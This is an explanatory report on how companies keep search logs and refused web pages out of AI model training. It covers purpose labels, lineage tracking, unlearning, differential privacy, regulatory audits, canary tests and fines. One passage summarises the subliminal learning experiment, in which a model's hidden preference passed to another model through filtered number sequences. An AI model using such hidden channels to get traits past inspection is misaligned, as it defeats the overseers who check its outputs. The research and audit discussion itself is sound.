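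The code that first records messaging data labels it MESSAGING_DATA. Every table that receives the data must have the same label, and a central configuration lists the purposes for which programs may read it. Suppose an engineer writes a query that counts each person's messages per day and saves the result in a new table. Before the query runs, a parser works out which tables it reads and writes, and a policy service checks the labels and the purpose. If the new table lacks the label, the engineer gets an error message with suggested repairs. If both checks pass, the service issues a signed token, which the storage system checks before releasing any data.

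Training jobs work similarly. Each has a "model type" that identifies its business purpose, such as a spam filter, and the model type also has a label. The job picks up the labels of the data it reads and passes them to the finished model and any temporary files. The software checks the job as a whole rather than each row. Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) extended the account to conversations with the AI assistant in its smart glasses. Lineage tracking follows this data from the web servers through the warehouse to each training job and each saved version of a model, and training starts only if the purpose is permitted for every dataset.

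By July 2025, Policy Zones was controlling access to millions of datasets and analysing tens of millions of data flows a day. Consent checks ran into the trillions every hour. These volumes show that such a system can run at the scale of a very large company, which was uncertain in 2021. Meta doesn't give a rate of missed flows or wrong labels, so its figures are less useful for judging accuracy than the Bing researchers' 60%.

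Meta has been fairly open about the difficulties. A complex rule could require work from hundreds or thousands of engineers, and connecting the major systems took years. Its policy language could originally express fine distinctions, but engineers couldn't understand why it had blocked them. Meta replaced it with simple flat labels and moved the fine distinctions into exceptions, which it calls reclassifications. It permits these after, for example, certain privacy-preserving calculations or an expert review.

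Engineers introduce each new rule in a "logging mode" that records violations without blocking them. Meta's tools simulate which data flows the rule would break and exempt those flows until someone repairs them, so a rule can be in force without covering all traffic. Some programs are too opaque for the software to follow, so Meta has gone back to keeping their data in separate silos. Users of the software can also override the label it infers for a training job.

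The labels enforce whatever policy Meta writes. If its lawyers decide that public posts may be used to train AI models, Policy Zones will let the posts through, as designed.

*Data Guard* (Tran, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, that hides the forbidden parts of a table and lets the job continue. If a member allows LinkedIn to use her employer's name for job recommendations but not for advertising, the recommendation team's query returns the name and the advertising team's query returns an empty cell. The system enforces more than 110 policies for over 50 purposes and protects more than 20,000 table accesses a day. It determines the purpose from the service account, the machine login that runs the job. An engineer who ran a training job from an account meant for something else would presumably get that account's view of the data.

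### What Google has published

Google's white paper describes the same parts. Google labels single items and whole datasets, and its policy engines read the labels. Sensors track data moving through its systems and raise alerts when somebody breaks a policy. The paper also lists filtering while a job runs and enforcement based on data lineage. As described, these controls would be enough to keep search logs out of a general model.

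Novak and colleagues' advice on labels and lineage is general enough to suit any company, and they give no figures comparable to Bing's or Meta's. The American trial's evidence about sharing search signals is more specific but older. It describes access control in which a person decides which purposes are allowed. That can work if the people who give approvals record what they approved and somebody checks later uses against those records.

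### Five datasets and a quality score

A made-up search company with its own assistant shows how labels behave when engineers start combining data. It has five datasets, each with a list of permitted uses:

- pages from sites that accept AI training: ranking and assistant training
- pages from sites that refuse it: ranking only
- search logs: ranking only
- chats from assistant users who agreed to training: assistant training only
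- a licensed encyclopaedia: ranking and assistant training

When a job combines datasets, the output may serve only the purposes that every input permits:

uses(output) = uses(input 1) ∩ uses(input 2) ∩ …

The symbol ∩ means "what the lists have in common". If an engineer joins the search logs to the pages to see how often people click on each page, the joined table may be used only for ranking, because that is the only use allowed for the logs.

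The engineer then calculates a score for each site from 0 to 1, based on how often visitors come straight back to the search results. The file lists only sites and their scores, in lines such as "bootrepairs.example, 0.71", with no queries or information about individual people. The rule still restricts the file to ranking because the scores come from the logs.

To get good text, the assistant team takes the pages whose sites accept training, keeps those from sites that score above 0.6, and adds the encyclopaedia. All the text comes from sources that permit assistant training, but click data determined which text was included. A lineage tool that follows only copied text would miss this and approve the job. GROK would have caught it, because it treated any column used in a filter as an input. Under that rule, the training set can be used only for ranking, so the software blocks the assistant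 team.

If the team adds the users' chats, the company may not use the resulting training set for anything, even though every person and site involved agreed to some use of their data. The chats may be used only for assistant training, and the rest of the data may now be used only for ranking, so no use is allowed for both.

In the talk *Policy Zones*, Meta engineer Waye (2025) listed this problem, known as label creep, among the main design challenges. A company can fix it by making an exception. For example, a reviewer might remove the label from a score averaged over thousands of visitors after deciding that the score no longer reveals anything about any one visitor.

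| Output | If the score keeps its label | If a reviewer removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks joined to pages | Ranking | Ranking |
| Site quality score | Ranking | Anything |
| Filtered pages and encyclopaedia | Ranking | Ranking, assistant training |
| The same with chats added | Nothing | Assistant training |
| Model trained on all of it | Nothing | Assistant training |

The reviewer may be right about privacy, but search clicks now help determine what an assistant learns. After the exception, none of the company's software will block the use of the score, because the score has no purpose label. An auditor who checks the training set only for search logs will miss the influence of those clicks, because the set contains no search logs.

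Replacing the label would be better than removing it. The reviewer could give the score a new label that permits ranking and spam detection. A separate decision, recorded with a name and a date, could later add assistant training. Meta's simplified system allows this kind of replacement. It takes more work than removing the label, and an engineer with a deadline will usually prefer to remove it.

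Data can also lose its labels by accident, such as when somebody downloads the scores into a spreadsheet and uploads them to another project, or runs a script that the lineage software can't read. Novak and colleagues warned that copying a model in a way that cuts it off from its earlier processing also breaks the lineage, and someone then has to carry its documentation over by hand.

### Why a model can have only one label

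Each row in a table can keep its own purpose label. Training uses all the rows to set the same model weights, so the finished model has to follow every row's restrictions. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) sets out the equivalent rule for security inside companies. A company may give an employee a fine-tuned model only if that employee has permission to read every document in its training set. By the same reasoning, a model trained on search-only data may be used only for search.

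Labelling training examples by source doesn't ensure that a model will follow a data-use policy, because its training objective is to predict the next piece of text and doesn't include obeying policies. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may learn something from source labels, but that this doesn't prove it will enforce them. Filtering the documents that the model retrieves later also doesn't undo what it learned in training.

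The cleanest arrangement is to keep separate versions of the model. The company trains a base model without search-only data and makes two copies. One copy becomes the assistant, and the search division trains the other on its logs. Nothing from the search copy returns to the base model. The American court record describes roughly this arrangement at Google. A lineage tool can check it easily, because any link from the search copy back to the base model or the assistant would be a violation.

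Because of this separation, the search division has to repeat its training every time the company releases a new base model. Separation is also harder within search than between search and the assistant. According to the CMA, publishers objected to Google's suggestion that it couldn't feasibly separate the model behind its AI answers from the one used in the rest of search.

**Exclusion before training.** A company can also leave the data out from the start, and good experimental evidence supports this. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the data used to pretrain models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They then tried to teach the models the missing subject with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. These models were far harder to teach than models whose makers had tried to suppress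 the knowledge after training, and the filtering caused no measurable loss of other abilities.

Even so, the models could use the excluded information if somebody put it in the prompt, as happens in grounding. Exclusion also works only if the company can recognise the material. A filter can look for the vocabulary of a subject like biology, but a news report whose publisher refused its use in training looks like any other page once it is copied onto a blog.

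In **distillation**, engineers train one model on the output of another. Google's disclosure about synthetic text does not rule out training a general model on a search model's output. A lineage system can track this if it treats all text from the search model as derived from search logs. It will lose track of text that returns to Google indirectly, for instance when people paste AI Overviews into their own websites and Google's crawler collects the pages.

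Inspecting the generated text isn't a reliable alternative. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate only sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, even after the researchers had filtered out suspicious sequences. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same base, as a search model and an assistant in the same company likely would. The experiment tested preferences and behaviour, though, so it doesn't show that a general model would pick up particular queries this way.

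### Removing data afterwards

If the controls fail, search logs or refused pages can end up in a model. Google told the UK regulator that it can't feasibly remove withheld pages from its search models. The certain way to remove data is to retrain the model from scratch without it. Companies would prefer machine unlearning, which adjusts the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data.

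A common way to make a trained model forget unwanted text is to reverse the usual training on that text, so that the model gets worse at predicting it, while continuing ordinary training on other text to protect the model's general ability. This often appears to work, because the model stops completing sentences from the unwanted text.

Companies often round a model's parameters to fewer digits to make it cheaper to run, but this can restore knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general ability. The models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost, and 83% after rounding to four bits per parameter. The likely reason is that unlearning had changed the parameters so little that many rounded to the same values as the original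 model's.

Further training can also bring the knowledge back. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), Hu and colleagues took models that had unlearned the Harry Potter books and trained them on general encyclopaedia text about the series. The models began to reproduce memorised passages from the books. A search company fine-tunes its models constantly, and some of the new text will cover the same subjects as the removed text, so the next update might undo a removal that had appeared successful.

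These results support Google's statement as it applies to editing a finished model. The material isn't permanent, though, because Google also trains new base models and can leave the withheld pages out of each one. The risk is greater for models that are never retrained from scratch. Meta describes training jobs that take a stored model, add new data and save it again, and a model updated this way could carry withheld text for years. With good lineage records, the company would at least know which models to retire, and a regulator would know which ones to ask about.

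### Training with a limit on what one record can do

Differential privacy approaches the problem from the other end. The company trains on the data but limits mathematically how much any single record can affect the finished model. A training method M meets the standard if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

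The left side is the probability that training produces a certain kind of model when the woman's query about epilepsy tablets is in the data. The right side contains the probability of the same result without her query. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the closer the two probabilities must be. At ε = 0.1, the probability with her query can be at most about 1.1 times the probability without it, and at ε = 2, about 7.4 times. The term δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which this limit fails.

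The usual technique, which Abadi and colleagues described in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), changes each training step. For a batch of B examples, the computer calculates the adjustment gᵢ that each example would make to the model. It shortens any adjustment larger than a fixed size C, adds them up, and adds random noise:

g = (1/B) · [ Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ], where the noise has standard deviation σC

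The cap limits how far one unusual query can move the model, and the noise hides what remains of its influence. The noise also hides patterns the model should learn, especially rare ones. Engineers compensate with much larger batches, which need more computing power.

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters trained from scratch with differential privacy (ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰). Google found that it performed about as well as models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier. That was a good result for the method, but few companies would accept such a loss of performance in their main assistant. It could be more acceptable in a small model that corrects spelling in queries.

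The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record, which for VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a person's searches filled ten such sequences, the ε for all of them together could reach 20, and e²⁰ is about 485 million, which is too weak a bound to offer useful protection. For search logs, the company would need to treat all of a user's searches as one record, which requires more noise or many more users. Publishers get even less protection, since an article that fifty websites have copied counts as fifty records.

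If a company trained a model using differential privacy with a small enough ε for each user, it would have a strong argument that the finished model is anonymous under the EDPB's test. But it would still need a lawful purpose for using the search logs in training. Differential privacy is designed to preserve patterns that many people share, such as how they phrase a question about a failing boiler and which answers satisfy them, and those patterns are most of what makes the logs valuable to an AI developer.

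## Whether an outsider can check the separation

Purpose labels and lineage records stay inside the company, so a newspaper or a regulator needs other evidence that they work. An outsider can inspect the company, test its finished models, or ask for training records that would be hard to fake.

### Fifteen years of assessments under an American order

Google has been under a US privacy order since 2011 because of Buzz, a social network it attached to Gmail. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. According to the FTC, Google agreed in a settlement to have independent outsiders assess its privacy practices every two years for 20 years. Bloomberg Law's *The FTC v. Google Saga* quotes a passage of the order that forbids Google to misrepresent "the purposes for which it collects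 and uses covered information", meaning personal information. Google would probably breach the order if it told Americans that it kept their searches out of model training and then trained on them.

The accounting firm PwC carried out the first assessment, which covered 29 October 2011 to 25 April 2012, according to Dark Reading's *Google Privacy Audit Leaves Lingering Questions*. The FTC charged that for several months in 2011 and 2012 Google placed advertising cookies on the computers of people using Apple's Safari browser, after telling them that Safari's default settings would block the cookies. Google paid $22.5 million to settle, without admitting liability. Jonathan Mayer, a researcher at Stanford, discovered the tracking, and Google stopped it in February 2012 after the Wall Street Journal reported it, according to Stanford CIS's *FTC Dings Google $22.5M in Safari Cookie Flap*.

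PwC's report was only 30 pages long. The Daily Herald reported that the law professor Chris Hoofnagle found "not a whiff of noncompliance" in what Google submitted to the FTC, although Google was facing claims at the time that it had intercepted people's internet traffic and scanned their emails.

Gray (2018) explained in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* how an assessor could miss so much. Google and Facebook had chosen a type of review called attestation, in which the assessor looks for evidence supporting what the company's managers say about their own controls. Google's review covered seven points, such as having a written privacy program and employees who work on it. Gray quoted a security expert who compared earning a similar certificate to clearing a high-jump bar that the jumper had designed. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*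 adds that companies choose the standard for their assessment and written policies often count as evidence.

EY's *Independent Assessor's Transmittal Letter on Google LLC's Privacy Program* (2022), which EPIC obtained, describes a later assessment. The accounting firm signed the letter in June 2018, and it covers the previous two years. EY interviewed staff, asked several people about the same control, watched controls operate and inspected documents. It reported that product teams had to describe how they would use data before launching anything Google considered likely to affect privacy, and that a reviewer read each description. Google's privacy engineers audited code. Once a year, product managers and technical leads had to confirm that the privacy policies matched what their products did, or identify the changes needed.

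Those are real controls, and a manager who has signed such a statement has something to lose if it is false. But the letter lists no control for tracing data from one product into another, and Gray had criticised the assessments for not mapping where consumer information went. EY could have confirmed that somebody reviewed the plan for a new ranking system without learning whether an engineer later copied its logs into a training set.

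An inspector could do better by trying to break the rule. Another security expert whom Gray quoted said that an assessor checks whether a company has a strong password policy, while an auditor tries to set a weak password. At a search company, the inspector could likewise submit a training job for the assistant with a table of search logs among its inputs, and see whether the software blocks it.

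An auditor who checks a small sample of past training jobs is likely to miss rare violations. If one job in a thousand used forbidden data, examining 100 at random would give about a 10% chance of finding a violation (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), and reaching 95% would take about 3,000. With a lineage system, the auditor can search every recorded job at once and spend the remaining time checking whether the record is complete. A good start would be to plant a marked row in the search logs and check that the lineage system tracks it.

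The public can't judge how thorough the FTC assessments were. EPIC (2012) complained that the FTC had withheld the first assessment's description of the audit process and the procedures for assessing controls. Gray wanted the assessors to report directly to the FTC. She also pointed to a 2014 case in which the FTC's settlement with a lender gave the agency access to the outside monitor's staff and working papers.

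Regulators who inspect a company directly can also fail to establish how it uses data. In 2012 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, investigated Google's new privacy policy on behalf of regulators across the EU. It sent Google two questionnaires, and some of the answers were incomplete, including those on what Google did with personal data. After several months the regulators concluded that they could not establish whether Google respected purpose limitation, according to CNIL's *Google's new privacy policy* (2012). One reason was that Google had merged more than 60 policies into one, which let it use a search query or a credit card number for the same purposes. When a company's policy allows such broad uses, an inspector can hardly show that it used data for the wrong purpose.

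### The Fitbit data silo

When Google bought the fitness-tracker maker Fitbit, it promised a narrower separation that should be easier to inspect. Under the commitments that the European Commission (2020) accepted, Google may not use health and wellness data from European users' Fitbit devices for advertising, and must keep it in a "data silo" apart from the data it does use for advertising. The law firm Linklaters called this kind of remedy innovative in *Google closes its acquisition of Fitbit following European Commission conditional clearance*.

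A monitoring trustee checks that Google complies with its commitments and reports to the Commission. In January 2021 the Commission approved ING Bank's London branch as trustee, according to the European Commission's *Monitoring Trustee in Case M.9660* (2021). The trustee can examine Google's records, staff, facilities and technical information, and may share its reports with Ireland's data protection regulator, according to EU Reporter. The commitments last ten years, and the Commission can extend the advertising part by up to ten more.

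The trustee is better placed than the FTC's assessors, because it reports to the Commission and checks Google against specific commitments that the Commission accepted. But Google proposes and pays the trustee, as the Robotics Law Journal (2021) noted. Agustín Reyna of the European consumer organisation BEUC told the journal he doubted a trustee could be effective, because the data separation was so complex.

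Australia's competition regulator rejected a similar undertaking from Google in December 2020, saying it wasn't satisfied that anyone could effectively monitor and enforce such a long-term promise in Australia. The undertaking included "auditable technical and process controls" on how Google stored the data.

Fitbit data is easier to separate than search data. It comes from identifiable devices, and Google promised to keep it out of one business, advertising, so a trustee can look for any link between the Fitbit data and the advertising systems. Search logs have to be available to the search division, which also trains generative models, so a trustee would have to examine the purpose of each job that used them. The Fitbit arrangement is a good precedent for giving an outsider access, but it doesn't show that an outsider could check a rule about purposes within a single division.

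### The UK's decision not to require an audit

While the CMA was drafting its rule on Google's use of publishers' pages, Cloudflare, the Financial Times, DMG Media and several trade bodies asked for an independent audit at the start, to set a baseline, and ongoing outside scrutiny. Google called a third-party audit inefficient and disproportionate and said its internal processes should be enough to demonstrate compliance. It also warned that the reporting duties across the CMA's proposed rules could divert money from innovation and investment in Britain.

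The CMA decided it didn't need an initial audit because Google would have to submit a plan and then regular reports. The plan had to cover Google's internal policies, how it would use technical measures to monitor and enforce them, and who would oversee the work. If the CMA has concerns, it can demand information, open an investigation or commission a report from a "skilled person", an independent expert.

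Google must also appoint a Nominated Officer to monitor its compliance. The CMA's *Notice under Section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2026) requires this officer to report how far Google has complied, in enough detail for the CMA to verify it, and to supply relevant data and internal documents. Google must describe how it made sure its controls work, for instance by trying to defeat them, and how it investigated complaints. The officer must declare that they took reasonable steps to satisfy themselves that the report is complete and accurate.

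The first report is due on 3 January 2027. It covers the six months to 3 December 2026, so it includes just one day on which the rule was in force. The second is due in July 2027, and later ones are due once a year. The CMA expects to make Google publish a summary or a version without confidential material.

This goes further than the FTC's arrangement, because the CMA wrote the requirements and can ask for the documents behind each answer. The CMA can fairly argue that Google should do most of the work, since Google has to prove its own compliance. But a baseline audit would have been most useful before the first report, because Google's existing training sets predate the rule and the CMA has no independent record of what they contain. The CMA had used a more demanding schedule when Google made commitments about replacing the cookies that track people across websites. The CMA's *Comparison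 of final commitments* (2022) provided for a quarterly statement validating Google's internal measures, prepared by Google or by a monitoring trustee if there was one. In the American search case, a technical committee helps oversee the remedies, but those concern what Google shares with rivals.

### Testing whether a model has seen a text

People without any access to the company can still question its models. A model usually predicts a text better if it trained on it, and membership inference uses this to guess what was in the training data. For a text x of T tokens, a common score is the average log-probability that the model gives each token:

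score(x) = (1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A higher score means that the model finds the text less surprising. The score isn't enough by itself, because a model also finds a cliché unsurprising, whether or not it has seen that particular sentence. A stronger test compares how likely the score would be in each case:

Λ(x) = Pr[score | trained with x] / Pr[score | trained without x]

If the likelihood ratio Λ is 20, the observed score is 20 times as likely from a model that trained on the text as from one that didn't. To estimate the two probabilities, researchers train many similar models, some with the text and some without it.

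Methods for detecting whether a document was used to train a large language model mostly work poorly. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2024) tested several methods on models with up to 12 billion parameters whose training data is public. In most settings the methods barely did better than guessing, because each document had appeared only a few times among a vast number of others and had little effect on the model.

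Hayes, Shumailov, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) ran the stronger comparison on models of up to a billion parameters in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The comparison could work, but in realistic conditions the area under the curve, which is the chance that a text from the training set scores higher than one from outside it, stayed below 0.7. Guessing gives 0.5. The researchers could also train as many comparison models as they needed, which a newspaper investigating Gemini can't do.

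A newspaper can test whether a model was trained on its article, but without comparable models trained without the article, it can't tell how often the test would wrongly implicate a company. Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr (2024) made this argument in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. Comparing the article with a later one doesn't solve the problem, because the two differ in subject and date as well as in whether the model was trained on them.

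### A canary test, worked through

Canaries avoid that difficulty because the publisher chooses the text at random. Suppose the newspaper writes 1,000 versions of a sentence about an invented ferry, identical except for a random nine-digit registration number. It picks one at random and puts it on pages whose robots.txt disallows Google-Extended. It never publishes the other 999, which serve as decoys. It deposits the full list with a notary so that nobody can accuse it of choosing the winning version afterwards.

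When the next Gemini model comes out, the newspaper scores all 1,000 versions. If the model never saw the planted sentence, that sentence is just one of 1,000 drawn at random, and it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The probability of a result at least this good by luck is:

p = (1 + number of decoys scoring at least as high) / (number of decoys + 1)

If three of 999 decoys score at least as high as the planted sentence, p = (1 + 3) / (999 + 1) = 0.004, or 1 in 250. If none do, p = 0.001. With only 19 decoys, the lowest possible p would be 0.05, so a publisher should make many. The calculation requires no assumptions about how the model works.

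This test works only if the model remembers the planted sentence. Meeus, Shilov, Faysse and de Montjoye (2024) tested this in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* by putting invented sentences into books and training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. Existing methods couldn't detect that the model had trained on the books, but the researchers could detect traps repeated about 100 times. A company that deletes duplicate passages before training would remove many of those repeats, even if it wasn't trying to defeat the test.

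The newspaper also needs the model's probabilities, which many chatbots don't show. It could ask the chatbot to complete the registration number instead, but a model can give the right number a higher probability than most decoys without ever producing it.

### What a negative or positive result shows

If the planted sentence ranks 400th, the newspaper has learned little. Google's quality filter may have dropped the page, or Google may have trained on it once without leaving a detectable trace. Suppose the newspaper thinks there is a 50% chance that Google used its pages, and the test would detect that use one time in ten, with a negligible rate of false alarms. A negative result lowers that chance only to about 47%.

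A positive result is much stronger evidence that the sentence reached the model, but it doesn't show that the search crawler collected it. Common Crawl may have copied the page, or another site may have republished it. The UK order allows Google to take pages from an open dataset even when the publisher has refused, so the same canary score could result from a breach or from permitted use.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book, though it hadn't memorised most of the books tested. Even memorisation this extensive doesn't show which copy the model learned from, because books that famous have been copied and quoted all over the internet.

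A publisher could test how its text reached Gemini by showing each crawler a different traceable sentence (a canary). If only the sentence shown to Googlebot turned up in Gemini, the text would almost certainly have passed through Google's search index. However, Google's spam policies forbid sites to show its crawler something different from what readers see, so a publisher who tried this could lose its place in search. A regulator could ask Google to allow the practice for a few test sites.

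If an AI Overview includes the ferry's number, Google may simply have fetched the page to write the answer. So the tester has to question the model with retrieval switched off, which the public can't do in Google Search.

People could test search logs in the same way by typing an invented phrase into the search engine many times. But Google filters its logs before training, and a privacy filter should remove an odd phrase that comes from only a handful of accounts. Neither test can detect the use of search signals to choose training pages, because that use adds no test phrase for the model to memorize.

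Canaries work much better inside the company. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes using them to check whether Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence, was memorising rare phrases from users' emails. An auditor could plant a few hundred marked records in the search logs each month, after the privacy filters, and require Google to score them on each new assistant model. Google's staff would have to be unable to recognise the records, but the auditor would see the probabilities the model assigned to them and would know how any memorised record had reached it.

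### Records that are hard to fake

An auditor would rather not have to guess from a model what data it was trained on. A company can already use cryptography to commit to a list of the documents it says it used. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each document, combines the fingerprints in pairs until only one is left, and publishes that one. If it later adds or removes a document, the list no longer matches the published fingerprint. To show that a document is on a list of a billion, the company has to reveal only about 30 fingerprints, or roughly a kilobyte. If the list is sorted by fingerprint, it can also prove that a particular fingerprint is absent by showing the two neighbours between which it would fall.

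Changing one comma in an article changes its fingerprint, so proving that the original isn't on the company's list doesn't rule out a slightly altered copy. The company could also publish one list and train on another. The difficult part is proving that the model was trained only on the data in the published list.

One way for an outsider to check is to repeat some of the training. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed that a developer hand over its data, code and copies of the model saved during training. The checker reruns selected stretches and sees whether the results match. They tried their methods on small language models. Rerunning even 1% of a frontier model's training would cost a great deal, and a checker who reran ten stretches out of a thousand would have only a 1% chance of including a single stretch that used forbidden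 data. Another drawback is that the developer would have to show the checker its data.

Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove mathematically that it trained a model on the data it committed to, without revealing that data. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas, Katz and Papadopoulos, 2024) describes such a proof for an image model with 10 million parameters. Checking the proof took a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes for each training step on 16 images. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and language models often have thousands of times as many parameters.

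Hardware is closer to practical use. Some recent processors, including Nvidia's data-centre chips, can run a job in a protected area and sign a statement of which code they loaded. Intel researchers combined such hardware with public logs in Atlas, a 2025 prototype they tried on two example pipelines. In principle, a chip could sign the list of datasets that went into each saved model.

A signed record of a training run would cover only that run, and somebody could fine-tune the model afterwards on an ordinary machine. The company would have to sign every later stage too, including the version that answers the public. Google designs many of its own AI chips, so an outsider would have to trust Google's hardware or have somebody else check it. The record also wouldn't show how an engineer had chosen the pages unless the company included the filtering program and the scores it used. Signed records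 would still make it much harder for a company to change its account after an investigation began.

### The EU's public training summaries

The training summaries that the EU's AI Act requires for general-purpose models are far simpler records, which developers write on a standard form. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a system for scoring these summaries. The system has 242 checks, each rated sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient and weighted by importance. It combines the results into two scores, one for transparency and one for how useful the information is to people trying to exercise their rights.

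In January 2026, researchers looked for the required summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They scored four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss public project, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document scored 33% and 25%, though the researchers weren't sure Microsoft had meant it as the required summary. When asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft had replied that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

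The larger companies published their summaries around the time that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The same team's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) found that transparency grades were mostly C and that usefulness grades ranged from C− to D. The form asks for the most relevant domains crawled, but no provider had said which websites it crawls. Google listed their sectors instead (educational, government, legal and research).

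By December the team had scored 64 summaries. This selection comes from the AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*, with transparency first and usefulness second in each cell:

| Model | Overall (%) | Crawled data (%) | User data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 90 / 97 | 100 / not applicable | 100 / not applicable |
| Microsoft MAI Code 1.1 Flash | 70 / 50 | 80 / 39 | 100 / 100 |
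| GPT-6 Astra | 66 / 47 | 73 / 24 | 74 / 50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 / 53 | 61 / 39 | 45 / 50 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | 58 / 49 | 69 / 24 | 45 / 50 |

The scores should be read with some caution because one researcher scored each of the original summaries and a second checked the result, rather than both scoring independently. Apertus also has an advantage, since a developer that trained on little besides public datasets has less to explain. The low marks for usefulness are still persuasive, because anyone can confirm that a newspaper can't learn from a list of sectors whether its articles are in the training set.

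A perfect score for a company's summary wouldn't verify the separation. The researchers can check whether the company filled in the form clearly, but they can't compare its answers with the data. A company that had trained on search logs could leave them out and still get an excellent score. The summary is mainly valuable as a public commitment. If a court later obtained lineage records that contradicted it, the company would have to explain a false statement as well as the training.

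### When keeping the promise pays

Since none of these checks is certain to catch a breach, a company's incentives matter. Suppose that breaking the promise would bring a gain of G, that the penalty is F, and that p is the chance that somebody detects the breach and proves it. A company that cares only about money keeps its promise if:

p × F > G

Suppose a company with a turnover of $400 billion, about the size of Alphabet in 2025, would gain $1 billion by secretly training on search data. The gain is an invented figure, and doubling it would double the chance of detection needed to deter the company.

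| Penalty | Amount | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| DMA maximum, 10% of turnover | $40 billion | Above 2.5% |
| GDPR maximum, 4% of turnover | $16 billion | Above 6.25% |
| 1% of turnover | $4 billion | Above 25% |
| 0.15% of turnover | $0.6 billion | None is high enough |

Regulators rarely impose fines near the legal maximums, which look large enough to deter breaches even when the chance of detection is small. Ireland's largest GDPR fine on Meta, €1.2 billion in 2023, was about 1% of Meta's turnover. Apple's first DMA fine, €500 million in 2025, was about 0.15% of its turnover. Those cases involved other kinds of breach, but they are a better guide than the maximums to what a company's lawyers will expect. Google's $22.5 million Safari penalty was smaller still, equal to about five hours of its 2011 revenue of nearly $38 billion.

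Jon Leibowitz, then the FTC's chairman, said that companies breaking its orders would pay "many times what it would have cost to comply". That may well have been true of the cookies, but the comparison leaves out what the company gained and the chance that it would never be caught. Hoofnagle argued in 2016 that fines on dominant platforms would need to reach at least $100 million to change their behaviour, according to Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC's Privacy Assessments*. Fines have since reached that level, but the companies have also grown.

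Each cap on fines also covers only some promises. The GDPR's cap applies to personal data, and the DMA's applies to the duties in that law, such as getting consent before combining personal data across services. If Google ignored a publisher's refusal, the most direct penalty would be under the UK's digital markets law, which also allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. An American newspaper would have to rely mainly on a contract or copyright claim.

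The condition leaves out some deterrents. People can sue. In September 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco awarded about $425 million against Google for collecting data from people who had switched off Web & App Activity. Employees can leak, as they did at Facebook, and secretly training a large model on forbidden data would need the cooperation of many engineers. Gray suggested that the FTC should do more to identify and support people who report violations, which would raise p more cheaply than most audits. The gain from misusing the data may also be small, as Google's own decision not to pretrain Gemini on search data suggests.

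The weak point is the chance of proving a breach, which differs greatly from one breach to another. Copying the raw search logs into Gemini's training data would leave entries in lineage records, and several people would know. Using a click-based score to choose which pages the model reads might look like ordinary quality filtering. If the chance of anyone proving that were one in a thousand, even a $40 billion fine would deter only gains below $40 million.

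### Orders to delete models

A regulator can also order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the face recognition models it had built with users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms that its Kurbo app had derived from children's data, and to pay $1.5 million. European regulators have a similar power, but must use it proportionately.

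If D is the cost of replacing the deleted model, including the lost time, the condition becomes:

p × (F + D) > G

D, the loss from deleting a model, might be a few weeks' work for a small model that picks which results to show, but it could run to billions of dollars for a base model behind dozens of products. Deleting a base model would therefore be a much stronger threat than a typical fine, but it would also disrupt customers who had done nothing wrong, so a regulator weighing proportionality would probably hesitate. The FTC's two cases involved narrow models at companies that could survive without them.

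The threat of deletion is weaker still because AI companies replace their main models every few months. The Irish inquiry into Google's PaLM 2, for example, began in September 2024, after Gemini had succeeded it. By the time a regulator orders deletion, the company may have retired the model and kept the money it made from it. The order would therefore have to cover the forbidden dataset and any newer model trained on that data or on the old model's output. The regulator would need the company's lineage records to identify those models.

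## How much advantage search data gives in AI

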